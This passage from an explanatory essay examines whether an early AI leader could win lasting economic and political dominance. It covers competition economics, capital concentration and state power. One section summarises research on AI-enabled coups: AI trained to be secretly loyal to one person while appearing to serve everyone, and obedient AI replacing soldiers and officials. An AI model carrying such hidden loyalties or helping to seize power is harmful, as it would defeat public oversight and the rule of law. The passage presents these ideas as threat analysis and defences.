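| $4,000 billion | $40 billion | 9 | 10% |
| $4,000 billion | $400 billion | 2 | 33% |

With a market size of $1,000 billion and a fixed cost of $10 billion per firm, nine firms would each earn $10 billion before fixed costs and break even. A tenth would reduce each firm's earnings to $8.3 billion, so all ten would lose money. If the fixed cost is $100 billion, two firms would each earn $111 billion and make a profit of $11 billion. A third would reduce each firm's earnings to $62.5 billion, which would not cover its fixed cost, so it would have no reason to enter.

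The lower rows of the table illustrate a point from the economist John Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). In some industries, the fixed cost is just the price of an efficient factory, which stays the same as the market grows, so there is room for more firms. In others, firms compete by spending more on advertising or research. A bigger market makes a better product more profitable, so every firm spends more, and those that fall behind lose their customers. Fixed costs then rise with the market, and the number of firms may not increase. Sutton studied food and drink industries in six countries and found that heavily advertised ones could stay concentrated however large their markets became.

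AI seems to be one of the industries where spending rises, because developers compete mainly by building better models. Korinek and Vipra write that rising costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is growing too. In 2024 they could not tell whether costs or the market would grow faster.

Since then, both have grown at similar rates. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue more than quadrupled in 2025 and grew another 3.5-fold by August 2026, to $105 billion, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their spending on compute has been growing three- to fourfold a year. If S and F grow equally fast, the number of firms in the formula stays the same.

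Today's market could not support many firms with fixed costs of $100 billion a year. In Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar estimates that customers outside China spent $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026. If five developers had shared that equally, each would have received $22 billion in revenue. Investors who fund development on a larger scale are betting that the market will grow much bigger.

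The formula also holds only if competition stays fairly mild. In an all-out price war between two firms with identical models, neither would recover its fixed costs, and a second firm that foresaw this would not enter. So a price war between today's developers is good for customers while it lasts, but it could leave fewer sellers afterwards.

### The record of entry

Korinek and Vipra had to revise their paper because the market changed so quickly. When they circulated the first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 had a large technical lead. At the end of that year, OpenAI's products accounted for 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft's, which used OpenAI's models, for another 30%. By November 2024, sixteen laboratories had produced models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard. OpenAI still had the top model, but its score implied that people would prefer its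 answers to those of Google's best model only about 55% of the time. Korinek and Vipra called the competition fierce and noted that many observers thought prices barely covered running costs.

Elon Musk founded xAI, one of the new competitors, in March 2023. Its Grok-2 model reached the top three within 17 months, which Korinek and Vipra took as a sign that anybody willing to spend enough could enter. But Musk was an unusually rich newcomer, and xAI found it harder to keep up with the leaders than to enter. xAI is now part of SpaceX, which rents many of its AI chips to Anthropic and Google.

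*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) is the best source for counting entrants. It uses records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can choose among hundreds of models. Three of the four researchers worked for Amazon or Microsoft, which both sell AI, but usage records are still better evidence than investors' surveys.

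The number of organisations with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Seventy-five of the 85 released open models, while the number with closed models had stayed at ten since April. DeepSeek alone reached about 20% of OpenRouter's traffic at its peak that year. This looks like two markets with different fixed costs. Many organisations can afford to build or adapt a good open model, but only a few can afford to compete at the frontier.

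Anthropic has had the most commercial success of any challenger. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue extrapolated to a full year) grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025. It reached about $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $81 billion by the end of October.

Reports differ on OpenAI's revenue. A report by You and Bye put it at over $40 billion in August. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, gave a figure of $50 billion in October, but Parekh put it at about $70 billion in late November. Anthropic has 62% of the two companies' combined revenue if OpenAI's is $50 billion, or 54% if it is $70 billion. Its share of the whole market is smaller, because these figures leave out Google and the Chinese developers.

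Anthropic's position is not secure either. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second. At that rate, revenue would more than quadruple in a year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, considers it a slowdown. He attributes it partly to customers who disliked some of Anthropic's new models and were impressed by OpenAI's. In three years, the largest share of revenue has already passed from another company to Anthropic.

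### Falling prices

The price of AI at a given level of ability has fallen sharply. Demirer and colleagues tracked the cheapest model on OpenRouter at each level and found that the price of GPT-4-level ability fell about a thousandfold in two years. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports a smaller fall, of around 90% in the first 16 months.

A monopolist whose costs fell would cut its prices too, so falling prices do not prove that competition is working. A 90% fall in 16 months is about 5.6-fold a year, close to the sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency that Ho and colleagues estimated, so lower costs could explain all of it. A thousandfold fall in two years is about 32-fold a year, which is harder to explain unless profit margins also narrowed, though estimates of efficiency gains vary widely too.

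Comparing open and closed models is more informative. At the same measured ability, open models cost about 90% less. By late 2025, at least ten competing companies were selling access to each of the 14 most widely available open models, whereas only a closed model's developer and its chosen partners can sell access to it. A later version of the study, written by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis for an economics journal, repeats the 90% figure.

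Despite that discount, open models had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Customers may trust them less, or the tests may not measure some of what closed models do better. In either case, a cheaper competitor with similar test scores does not force a leading developer to match its price.

Leading developers rarely cut the price of an existing model. The price of closed models changed in only 0.9% of weeks, weighted by use, compared with 10.5% for open ones. Instead, developers release a better model at a similar price, as Anthropic did when it replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 4 Sonnet. Customers moved to the better models, so the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat in 2025. Competition from followers soon makes old abilities cheap, but a developer can keep charging a high price as long as it has newer ones to sell.

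The Toulouse economists expect cheap open models to divide the market. Customers who gain little from better AI would take the cheap model, and those who gain most would stay with the expensive one. The established developer would then cut its prices for customers in between, who might otherwise leave.

That high price has not yet produced monopoly profits. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 11% in the third quarter of 2026, so it kept about $1.8 billion of its $16.8 billion in revenue. But a company that charges far more than its running costs can still have a low margin if it spends the difference on research. In Sutton's account, that spending keeps smaller firms out.

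### How readily customers switch

The leading developer on OpenRouter changes often, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. The ten most-used models in December had about 60% of the traffic, and none of them existed in February. But OpenRouter attracts start-ups and programmers, and its purpose is to make switching easy, so its data probably overstate how readily ordinary customers switch.

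Larger firms seem less likely to switch models. On Azure, the share of firms that used more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025, but most of those firms did more than 90% of their work with a single model. Demirer and colleagues conclude that these firms were trying out alternatives rather than dividing their work among suppliers. Azure mainly offered OpenAI's models at the time, and a firm that used two of them counted as using more than one model, so switching between developers was even rarer.

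New models also take little business from rival developers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports this as a general pattern. As long as the market keeps growing, a newcomer can do well without persuading anybody to switch, because it can win customers who are new to AI or have found new uses for it. If growth slowed, customers' loyalty would become a much bigger obstacle.

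Even when companies sell the same open model, customers do not rush to the cheapest seller as one might expect. One study found that when a company cut its price by 10%, use of its service rose by about 11%. However, the sellers differ in speed and reliability, and the study measured day-to-day responses, which could be much smaller than responses over a year.

Cost may give businesses a stronger reason to switch. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Matt Rogers, who runs the technology company Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" for AI developers. Anthropic's revenue has kept rising since those comments in June, so any switching has been too small to stop its growth.

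More capable AI could raise or lower switching costs. An AI system could test competing products and move a company's files and software to a new supplier, which is tedious work for people. But an AI worker that had spent years learning how a company operates would be hard to replace, much like an experienced employee. Its supplier could protect its position by preventing customers from transferring what the AI had learned to a competitor's system.

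### What could close the market

Korinek and Vipra worry that the market might "tip", as many markets for online platforms did. Those markets also began with a first mover. New firms then entered for years and lost heavily, until most gave up and the few that remained earned monopoly profits. Something similar has already happened to some smaller AI developers. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a comparable deal with Adept, and Google made one with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think rising development costs played an important part in these deals.

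It is easier for a good new product to attract its first customers in AI than in online platforms such as social networks. People join a social network because their friends are on it, but a ChatGPT user gains little directly when somebody else starts using ChatGPT.

**Learning from users.** Users' data can improve a model, and a better model attracts more users. This loop could shut newcomers out, but Korinek and Vipra point out that user data are not the main source of improvement. They also cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that followers can benefit more than the leader if each batch of data is worth much less than the one before. For example, if every tenfold increase in data adds one point to a model's score, a firm with a million examples needs nine million more to gain a point, while a firm with a thousand needs only nine thousand more.

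A software intelligence explosion could keep new firms out of the market even if customers were willing to switch, and Korinek and Vipra warn that it could create a large monopoly. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's business plan depends on self-improving AI, and the company tells investors that it would otherwise lose to its rivals.

Deals with suppliers and investors could keep new firms out. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI originally made it OpenAI's only cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft, which was building its own models, could have used this position to cripple OpenAI. A cloud company could also favour a developer it had invested in and refuse to serve newcomers. Korinek and Vipra also report that in October 2024 OpenAI asked investors not to fund its rivals.

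Such ties can also benefit customers. If a cloud company charges twice its costs and an AI developer then charges twice what it pays the cloud company, the customer pays four times the original cost. A single company that did both jobs might charge only twice that cost.

The exclusive deals have not lasted so far. Microsoft gave up its exclusive position in January 2025, and OpenAI now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. In November 2025, Microsoft and Nvidia, which had both invested in OpenAI, agreed to invest in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that "strategic business partners" hold most of a class of its non-voting shares. Those partners cannot outvote the founders, but they profit when Anthropic does well, which gives them some reason to prefer it to a newcomer.

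**Safety rules.** Testing, security and legal advice cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. A rule that cost $100 million a year would add 1% to the expenses of a company that spends $10 billion but triple those of a company that spends $50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, reserves its strictest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

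A ban on releasing the weights of powerful models would probably do more to protect the leaders, because it would remove their cheapest competitors. Korinek and Vipra suggest that governments could help newcomers by encouraging open models and making leaders disclose research results, but they accept that both policies could be unsafe. A government would therefore have to weigh the risk of monopoly against the risk of dangerous AI.

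**Competing with customers.** A developer could use its best AI to enter other industries, as Hanson's imaginary UberTool did, instead of selling it to the firms already there. Suppose a software company pays a developer $1 million a year for AI and makes a profit of $5 million. If the developer could copy the company's product cheaply, it might give up the $1 million to pursue the $5 million. But if a second supplier sold equally good AI, the software company could use that to defend itself, and the developer's other customers might switch too if it seemed likely to compete with them next. The strategy therefore suits a developer that already has a long lead.

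An AI developer can favour some customers over others. OpenAI gave Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley early access to GPT-4, which put them ahead of their competitors. Korinek and Vipra suggest treating very powerful models like electricity networks, whose owners must often serve similar customers on the same terms.

### What competition authorities have done

Competition authorities began examining the AI industry early. In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In its report a year later, the FTC warned that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to change cloud providers. In July 2024, the American, British and EU authorities issued a rare joint statement about partnerships that might reduce competition and concentrated control of AI's inputs.

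Competition authorities have mostly not intervened in partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority published principles for AI markets in 2023, but decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation. It had already reached the same conclusion about Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic. The European Commission also examined Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. In December 2025, it opened a case into whether Meta was unfairly keeping rival AI assistants off WhatsApp.

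The strongest antitrust action so far came from a case about internet search. In September 2025, an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its search engine and its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. The ruling stops Google from paying phone makers to carry only its AI assistant, but it does not limit how far ahead Google's models can get.

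In September 2026, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The announcement came a day after technology leaders signed a voluntary agreement on AI at the White House (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026). The investigation is about harm to consumers, not monopoly. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that officials are looking into unfair or deceptive acts and may demand information from the companies.

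Competition law might do little against a first mover that simply built better AI. In the United States and the EU, a company may legally hold a monopoly as long as it doesn't use unfair methods to gain or protect it. Cases also take a long time. The American government sued Google over search in October 2020, almost five years before the judge ordered any remedy. In Davidson's example, a company has nine months before a rival matches its AI. Authorities can act much faster against mergers, which they can challenge in advance, but that power doesn't apply to a company that grows by building its own factories and data centres.

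## Whether owning capital would be enough to stay dominant

Lasting dominance might also go to people who had no part in building abundance-generating AI. If machines did nearly all the work, nearly all income would go to their owners, and the largest fortunes could keep growing faster than the rest even if every AI company had strong competitors. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that without heavy redistribution, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when AI replaces labour, or to their heirs.

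The economist Thomas Piketty similarly argued in his 2013 book *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* that inequality tends to grow over generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think this wasn't true in the past but probably will be in the future.

### Why piling up capital has not been enough so far

In the past, the need for workers has limited what the rich could gain by accumulating more capital. A worker gets little use from extra hammers, so as hammers pile up, each one earns less for its owner. Employers also compete harder for people to use them, which raises wages.

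The strength of this brake depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Sytsma's appendix applied to AI and people. Here it applies to machines and workers: if wages rise by 1% compared with the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker. A similar formula gives output:

Y = (aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

where K is capital, L is labour and a sets their relative importance. If capital and labour each earn what they add to output, then

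capital income / labour income = a/(1 − a) × (K/L)^ρ

Suppose capital starts with 35% of all income, so the ratio of capital income to wages is 0.54, and capital per worker then grows tenfold. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, is 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.054 and capital's share to about 5%. Owners earn 79% less than before despite having ten times as much capital, while wages more than double. If σ is 2, the ratio rises to 1.7 and capital's share to about 63%. Owners earn 5.6 times as much as before, while wages rise by only about 76%.

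Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. They expect this to change because robots could operate the machines that now need workers. Adding machines would then no longer create a shortage of workers.

### How small differences compound

If two people start with equal fortunes and reinvest everything, one earning 20% a year and the other 15%, the first will be about 8 times as rich after 50 years ((1.20/1.15)^50). Spending habits can matter even more. If both earn 20% but one of them spends half the return each year, the other will be about 78 times as rich after 50 years.

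Rich investors often earn higher returns because they can pay for better advice and buy into private companies closed to small savers. A first mover might earn higher returns because nobody else would have AI as good. Suppose it earned 100% a year for five years while everyone else earned 20%. Its fortune would grow nearly 13-fold relative to theirs, and it would keep that gain even if its rivals then earned the same return.

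Five such years would raise the share of an owner who began with 1% of the world's capital to only about 11.5%, still well short of dominance. With the smaller advantage of 20% against 15%, the same owner would need about 108 years to reach half. A company could reach half within a few years only at the extreme growth rates that Davidson considers when he asks whether a single company could outgrow the world.

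Owners also have to avoid ruin. Suppose shares in one company are equally likely to rise 60% or fall 50% in any year. Their average gain is 5%, but a good year and a bad year turn $100 into $80. An investor who kept a sixth of their money in the shares and the rest in cash, and restored that balance every year, would finish those two years with slightly more than $100. Trammell and Patel expect long-run wealth to go to patient investors who manage risk this way. Founders usually have most of their wealth in one company, and they have to sell part of it to others to spread the risk.

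Trammell and Patel apply the same reasoning to countries. For 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their underused labour more productive. Once production no longer needs labour, each country's income per person should stay roughly proportional to the capital it started with.

### What a first mover would have to share

In the past, most of the profit from a new technology has gone to the owners of whatever it made more useful. Railways, for example, benefited people who traded goods more than people who owned the track. For AI, the equivalents of those traders include chip makers, power companies and landowners with good sites for data centres.

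A first mover that needs outside money also has to share its gains with investors. Suppose the founders own 10% of a company worth $1 trillion, a stake worth $100 billion. If the company grows tenfold by reinvesting its profits, their stake grows to $1 trillion. If it grows tenfold by selling new shares at a fair price, they own 1% of a $10 trillion company, which is still $100 billion.

Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, shows how widely a leading developer may have to share its profits. Amazon owns 14.6% of it and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The seven founders together own 12.6%, according to *Anthropic IPO* (24/7 Wall St., 2026). If Anthropic became the first mover, Amazon and Google, which compete with it, would each receive more of the profits than all its founders combined.

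Amazon and Google also earn money from Anthropic as suppliers. Anthropic has promised to spend about $121 billion with Google by 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the computing power. About 44% of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a fee. Another supplier, Broadcom, sells Anthropic computing equipment, offers loans to help pay for it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's shares (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

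Anthropic is far from financing its own growth. It will keep about $117 billion from the share sales, and it has to pay about $71 billion under existing contracts in the year starting in October 2026, mostly for compute and infrastructure.

The founders have a larger share of the votes than of the profits. A special share gives them 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. The founders and the trust could therefore reinvest every dollar of profit, but the resulting wealth would still belong to all the shareholders.

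The founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, but the pledges are not legally binding (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*). Charity would not necessarily stop a fortune from growing, because American foundations generally have to spend only 5% of their assets a year. A foundation that earned 20% a year and spent only the minimum would still grow by about 14%.

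### Who can buy shares in AI companies

Ordinary savers could keep up with the owners of AI companies if they owned part of those companies. But private firms, which are harder for ordinary savers to invest in, increased their share of American corporate capital from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel attribute this largely to the growing importance of proprietary technology. Outsiders find such technology hard to value, and a company that explains it publicly may help its competitors.

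In December 2025 they complained that American pension savers could not invest directly in xAI. Two large listings in 2026 have since opened much of the industry to public investors. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised $75 billion in the summer, and Anthropic (2026) announced in November that its offering had raised about $93.5 billion. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of the offered shares for individuals (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). Many more Americans may come to own Anthropic shares through index funds and pension plans (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

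However, the whole offering was only about 8% of the company, and much of Anthropic's growth happened before the public could invest. Private investors valued it at $61.5 billion in March 2025. At its listing price it was worth about $1.1 trillion, or 18 times as much. Early investors gained less than that because the company had issued new shares since then. One of them, the investment firm Iconiq, has invested more than $6 billion since 2025 and holds a stake worth more than $26 billion.

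OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing to the first half of 2027 and is seeking up to $20 billion from private investors, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had hoped to raise $30 billion but found less interest than it expected. Trammell and Patel predicted that companies would stop listing once a few people owned nearly everything. For now, developers need so much money that they have good reason to sell shares to the public.

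Listing AI companies on the stock market does little for people who have nothing to invest. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%. If AI companies made American shareholders $1 trillion richer, and the gain were split in those proportions, the poorest half would receive $10 billion, or about $60 each.

### How far capital's share would rise

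The economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income substantially, but he argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that Trammell and Patel jump from a rising share to a share of 100%. Labour's share would fall to zero only if machines were perfect substitutes for people in everything, or if capital grew faster than labour forever.

Endless growth requires investors to keep earning enough to make saving worthwhile. Albrecht suggests they might need 3% a year as a reward for waiting, plus enough to cover the falling value of their machines. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value each year as better chips replace it, which would bring the required return to 33%. So rapid progress makes machines more expensive to own, even as it helps them replace workers.

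In the earlier formula, with σ at 2 and capital's share starting at 35%, the return on capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 35% of its original level. The table assumes an initial return of 40% a year, before subtracting depreciation.

| Return investors need | Capital per worker when growth stops | Capital's final share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | never stops growing | approaches 100% |
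| 20% | 19 times the starting level | 70% |
| 33% | 1.9 times the starting level | 42% |

But robots might earn far more than 40%. A robot economy that doubled every year, as Davidson expected soon after AGI, would easily exceed a 33% threshold. It would have to stay above that threshold as land, energy and materials became scarce, though, and Albrecht doubts that it could do so forever.

If capital's share of income were 70% rather than 100%, people without inherited wealth could still save from their wages, which would leave much more room for new fortunes. But owners could become dominant well before labour's share reached zero.

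### Whether people would still have paid work

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, expects people to keep paying for human work. In *AI and the Human Condition*, he points out that 81% of Americans worked in agriculture in 1810 and only 1% did two centuries later. Machines replaced the farm workers, and people moved into jobs nobody in 1810 could have imagined. Thompson gives the example of podcasting, where he thinks listeners want to hear a particular person, mistakes included. He also thinks AI art will make human art more valuable.

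If people spent a growing part of their income on human performers, carers and artists, labour could keep a substantial share of income. Trammell and Patel reply that full automation requires only that each product have a machine-made alternative close enough that buyers do not shift their spending to the human version as the machine-made one becomes cheap. They accept that even then people might still work and even earn very high wages.

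Spending on human work would support workers' incomes, but it might also do little to slow the richest owners' accumulation of capital. Patel doubts that sports and restaurants would hold back the construction of a Dyson sphere, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun. An owner who reinvests nearly everything would buy robots and energy, and spend little on human work.

Thompson also asks whether it would matter who owned the robots if everyone had everything they wanted. It might not matter for people's material comfort, but those with no capital or wages would depend on owners or governments to keep providing for them. A large enough owner could still decide what most of the world's machines were used for.

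### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel propose a global tax on capital that rises with wealth. They admit that it would slow growth more than such taxes do now, because growth would come mainly from reinvested profits. They would accept the slower growth to keep ownership from becoming ever more concentrated.

Albrecht argues that workers would bear the tax for as long as they still earned wages. If savers insist on 5% a year after tax, an investment taxed at 50% has to earn 10% before tax. Investors would stop funding anything that earned less, so workers would have fewer machines and lower wages. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it. This objection is strong during the transition but matters much less once wages are a negligible part of income, which is the situation Trammell and Patel have in mind.

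Tom Holden, another critic, would tax consumption instead. In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note agreeing that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue shared equally among everyone, would not discourage saving. Such a tax could give everyone a good income, but if large investors earned higher returns than small ones, ownership would still become concentrated, so the tax would not prevent dominance.

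Governments would also have to agree on any capital tax, and robot factories could make agreement harder. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries. One country raises its tax, so the investor puts all new investment in the other. At a 5% return, it takes almost a decade before the low-tax country has twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, while at a 100% return it takes less than a year.

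Larger countries can now pressure tax havens. In 2010 the United States got Switzerland to give up its banking secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But if growth depended only on capital, the country that attracted the most capital might outgrow the others and ignore their threats. The dominant country might then be the one with the lowest taxes, even if another had built the AI first.

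### Whether the owners would still be people

In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but he does not think the world they describe makes sense. They assume that people stay in control of AIs far more capable than themselves, and that the law protects property however much one person owns. Thompson also finds it implausible that such powerful AI would remain under human control and subject to today's property laws, and Yudkowsky compared relying on those laws to waving a claim of ownership at the sea.

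The assumption Mowshowitz finds strangest is that AIs would not become the main owners of capital themselves. If the law let AIs own property, the best investors would be AIs, and they would eventually own nearly everything. If it did not, he thinks AIs would find it very difficult to do business. That difficulty looks solvable, because AIs could spend their owners' money without owning it, as employees do with their employers' money. But this works only if the AIs keep serving the people they work for.

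Trammell and Patel explore what follows if Piketty's model applies to an automated economy, so these objections don't undermine their reasoning, but they do make its conclusion less likely to come true. The objections also matter for the first mover. An investor who owns 10% of every AI company depends on courts and governments to enforce that ownership. If those institutions failed, the shares could become worthless, while whoever directly controlled the most capable AI might still be able to use it.

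## Whether economic dominance could become political control

A company could own most of the world's factories and still have to obey the governments where those factories stood. It would have no army, and it would own the factories only because courts and police enforced its property rights. To gain lasting political control, a first mover would have to capture a government, make governments unimportant, or be a government itself. AI might help with any of these by removing rulers' long-standing need for other people to carry out their orders.

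### Why rulers have needed other people's help

In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take over the government and sent troops into Moscow. An elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could remove this kind of safeguard. Someone seizing a country needs soldiers to use force and officials to govern afterwards, and any of them might refuse or expose the plan. If AI could do their jobs, a small group could manage without them. The report describes three dangers. Developers might build AI to obey a particular leader instead of the law. Someone might make AI secretly loyal to one person while it appeared to serve everyone. Or a few people might have sole access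 to the most powerful systems.

Large projects have involved many people. Hadshar points out in a profile of the problem for 80,000 Hours that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million. If a plot needs 1,000 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. With ten people, that chance is about 90%.

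AI workers would also be less independent of one another than human workers. Soldiers given an illegal order may each react differently, while copies of one model will probably all react alike. AI could therefore be a better safeguard than people if its developer had trained it well to refuse such orders, but a much worse one if somebody had tampered with the training.

Even a technical lead of a few months might be enough for the group to take political control, because it would need the lead only for as long as the attempt took. It would not have to outgrow anyone economically first.

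However, the argument depends on the state having already given AI much of its military and administrative work. 80,000 Hours hopes that armed forces will be careful about this but worries that rivalry between great powers will rush them. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, though all the evidence for that comes from a time when plotters needed other people's help. Plotters might also hesitate if they doubted their AI's obedience, since it could turn on them. Taking over even the most powerful government would still leave other governments outside their control.

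Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to train AI to refuse to help anyone seize power, and auditors to check it for hidden loyalties. They would also give several institutions access to the best systems, so that no single group has abilities everyone else lacks.

### Influence without a coup

A rich company might be able to control a government without overthrowing it. Governments today have selfish reasons to look after their citizens, because healthy and educated people produce more and pay more tax. 80,000 Hours warns that this incentive could disappear if machines did the work and AI companies supplied nearly all public revenue. Elections would continue, but the government would have much more to lose by upsetting the companies than by upsetting voters.

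Governments that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison, and many of them are undemocratic. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government gets a lot of money from sources other than ordinary taxpayers, but Norway is a weak test because most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

AI could also make lobbying much more intensive. Assigning 100 specialists to each of the 535 members of the US Congress would cost a company $10.7 billion a year, at $200,000 a person. If AI did the same work for a hundredth of the price, it would cost $107 million, which a large company could easily afford. The AI could study each member's concerns and offer help with re-election. 80,000 Hours does not know how well this would work, since people may already be quite good at resisting persuasion. The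 company's opponents could also use AI, though theirs might be worse.

A government may also come to depend on one supplier. Hadshar's profile includes an invented company, Apex AI, whose early lead wins it three of the nine seats on a council that oversees American AI. Apex also provides the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Nobody has used violence or broken into anything, but the president drops his proposal to block Apex's merger with its main rival after economic models produced for the council predict collapse if he goes ahead.

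A dispute between SpaceX and the US government showed this kind of dependence on a small scale. In June 2025, after President Trump threatened to cancel Elon Musk's government contracts, Musk said SpaceX would start retiring its Dragon spacecraft, which NASA relied on to take astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. SpaceX also needed the contracts, so each side could hurt the other. A government that bought AI from several comparable suppliers would be less vulnerable to such threats, so competition among leading AI developers protects political independence as well as keeping prices down.

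### What a state can do to a company

Governments have often brought powerful companies under control. The United States took over its railways in December 1917, during the First World War, and ran them for 26 months. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group's stock market listing, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin.

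The American government's quick interventions over access to Anthropic's Mythos and Claude Fable 5 in 2026 are good evidence that a company with some of the world's best models still cannot ignore the state.

Ordinary taxes would help too. A company that doubled its capital every year by reinvesting all its profits would be 32 times as large after five years. If the government took half the profits, the company would be only 7.6 times as large, and the government could spend the tax revenue on its own machines.

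If AI does the research, a government that seizes an AI company's data centres and model weights also gets most of its workforce. Before such automation, seizure might have been pointless because the engineers could resign. The company can't easily move its data centres abroad to escape.

But a state has to notice the danger in time. A company that kept its best model secret, as some of the earlier scenarios assume, might be far ahead before officials, who might also be getting advice from that company's AI, understood what it had. The state's advantage is therefore greatest early, before the company is rich and public services depend on it.

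### What would stop the state

If a government took over the leading company, the monopoly would continue under an owner with an army. 80,000 Hours warns that closer government oversight could make it harder for companies to grab power but easier for officials.

Courts are one restraint. In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to do it, and he gave the mills back. But courts rely on officials who will obey their rulings against the president's wishes. If AI systems that obeyed only the president ran the mills and government agencies, judges would have no officials to carry out their rulings.

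Elections might be too slow to stop economic dominance from becoming political control. Eth and Davidson's examples of a software intelligence explosion last eight to 20 months, while American presidents serve four-year terms. A president who took office shortly before the explosion could still be serving when it ended. Strikes and mass protests, which have brought down many governments between elections, would also lose much of their force if the economy no longer depended on the strikers' work.

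Most of the remedies would divide control before anyone has too much of it. 80,000 Hours suggests giving legislators and auditors access to the best models, protecting whistleblowers, and building data centres in several democracies. An allied country with its own data centres would be harder to dominate than one that rented everything from the leader.

This has a drawback, because a single project would face less pressure to neglect safety in order to win, and fewer people would have access to dangerous abilities. 80,000 Hours accepts both points but thinks regulation and international agreements could reduce the same risks. The race to become the single project could also be very dangerous.

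### Sabotage by rival states

Foreign governments might stop a leading AI developer before it became dominant. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that this threat already exists. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would fear defeat if it succeeded and catastrophe if it lost control of the AI. They could respond with sabotage, starting with cyberattacks and escalating as far as strikes on data centres. The threat of sabotage should therefore deter any state from trying. The three call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

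In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt the comparison between sabotage and nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and a country with submarines can retaliate afterwards. Sabotage has to come before the leader succeeds, so rivals must judge how far a secret project has got. They must also decide how much progress is too much, which is hard when progress consists of many small improvements.

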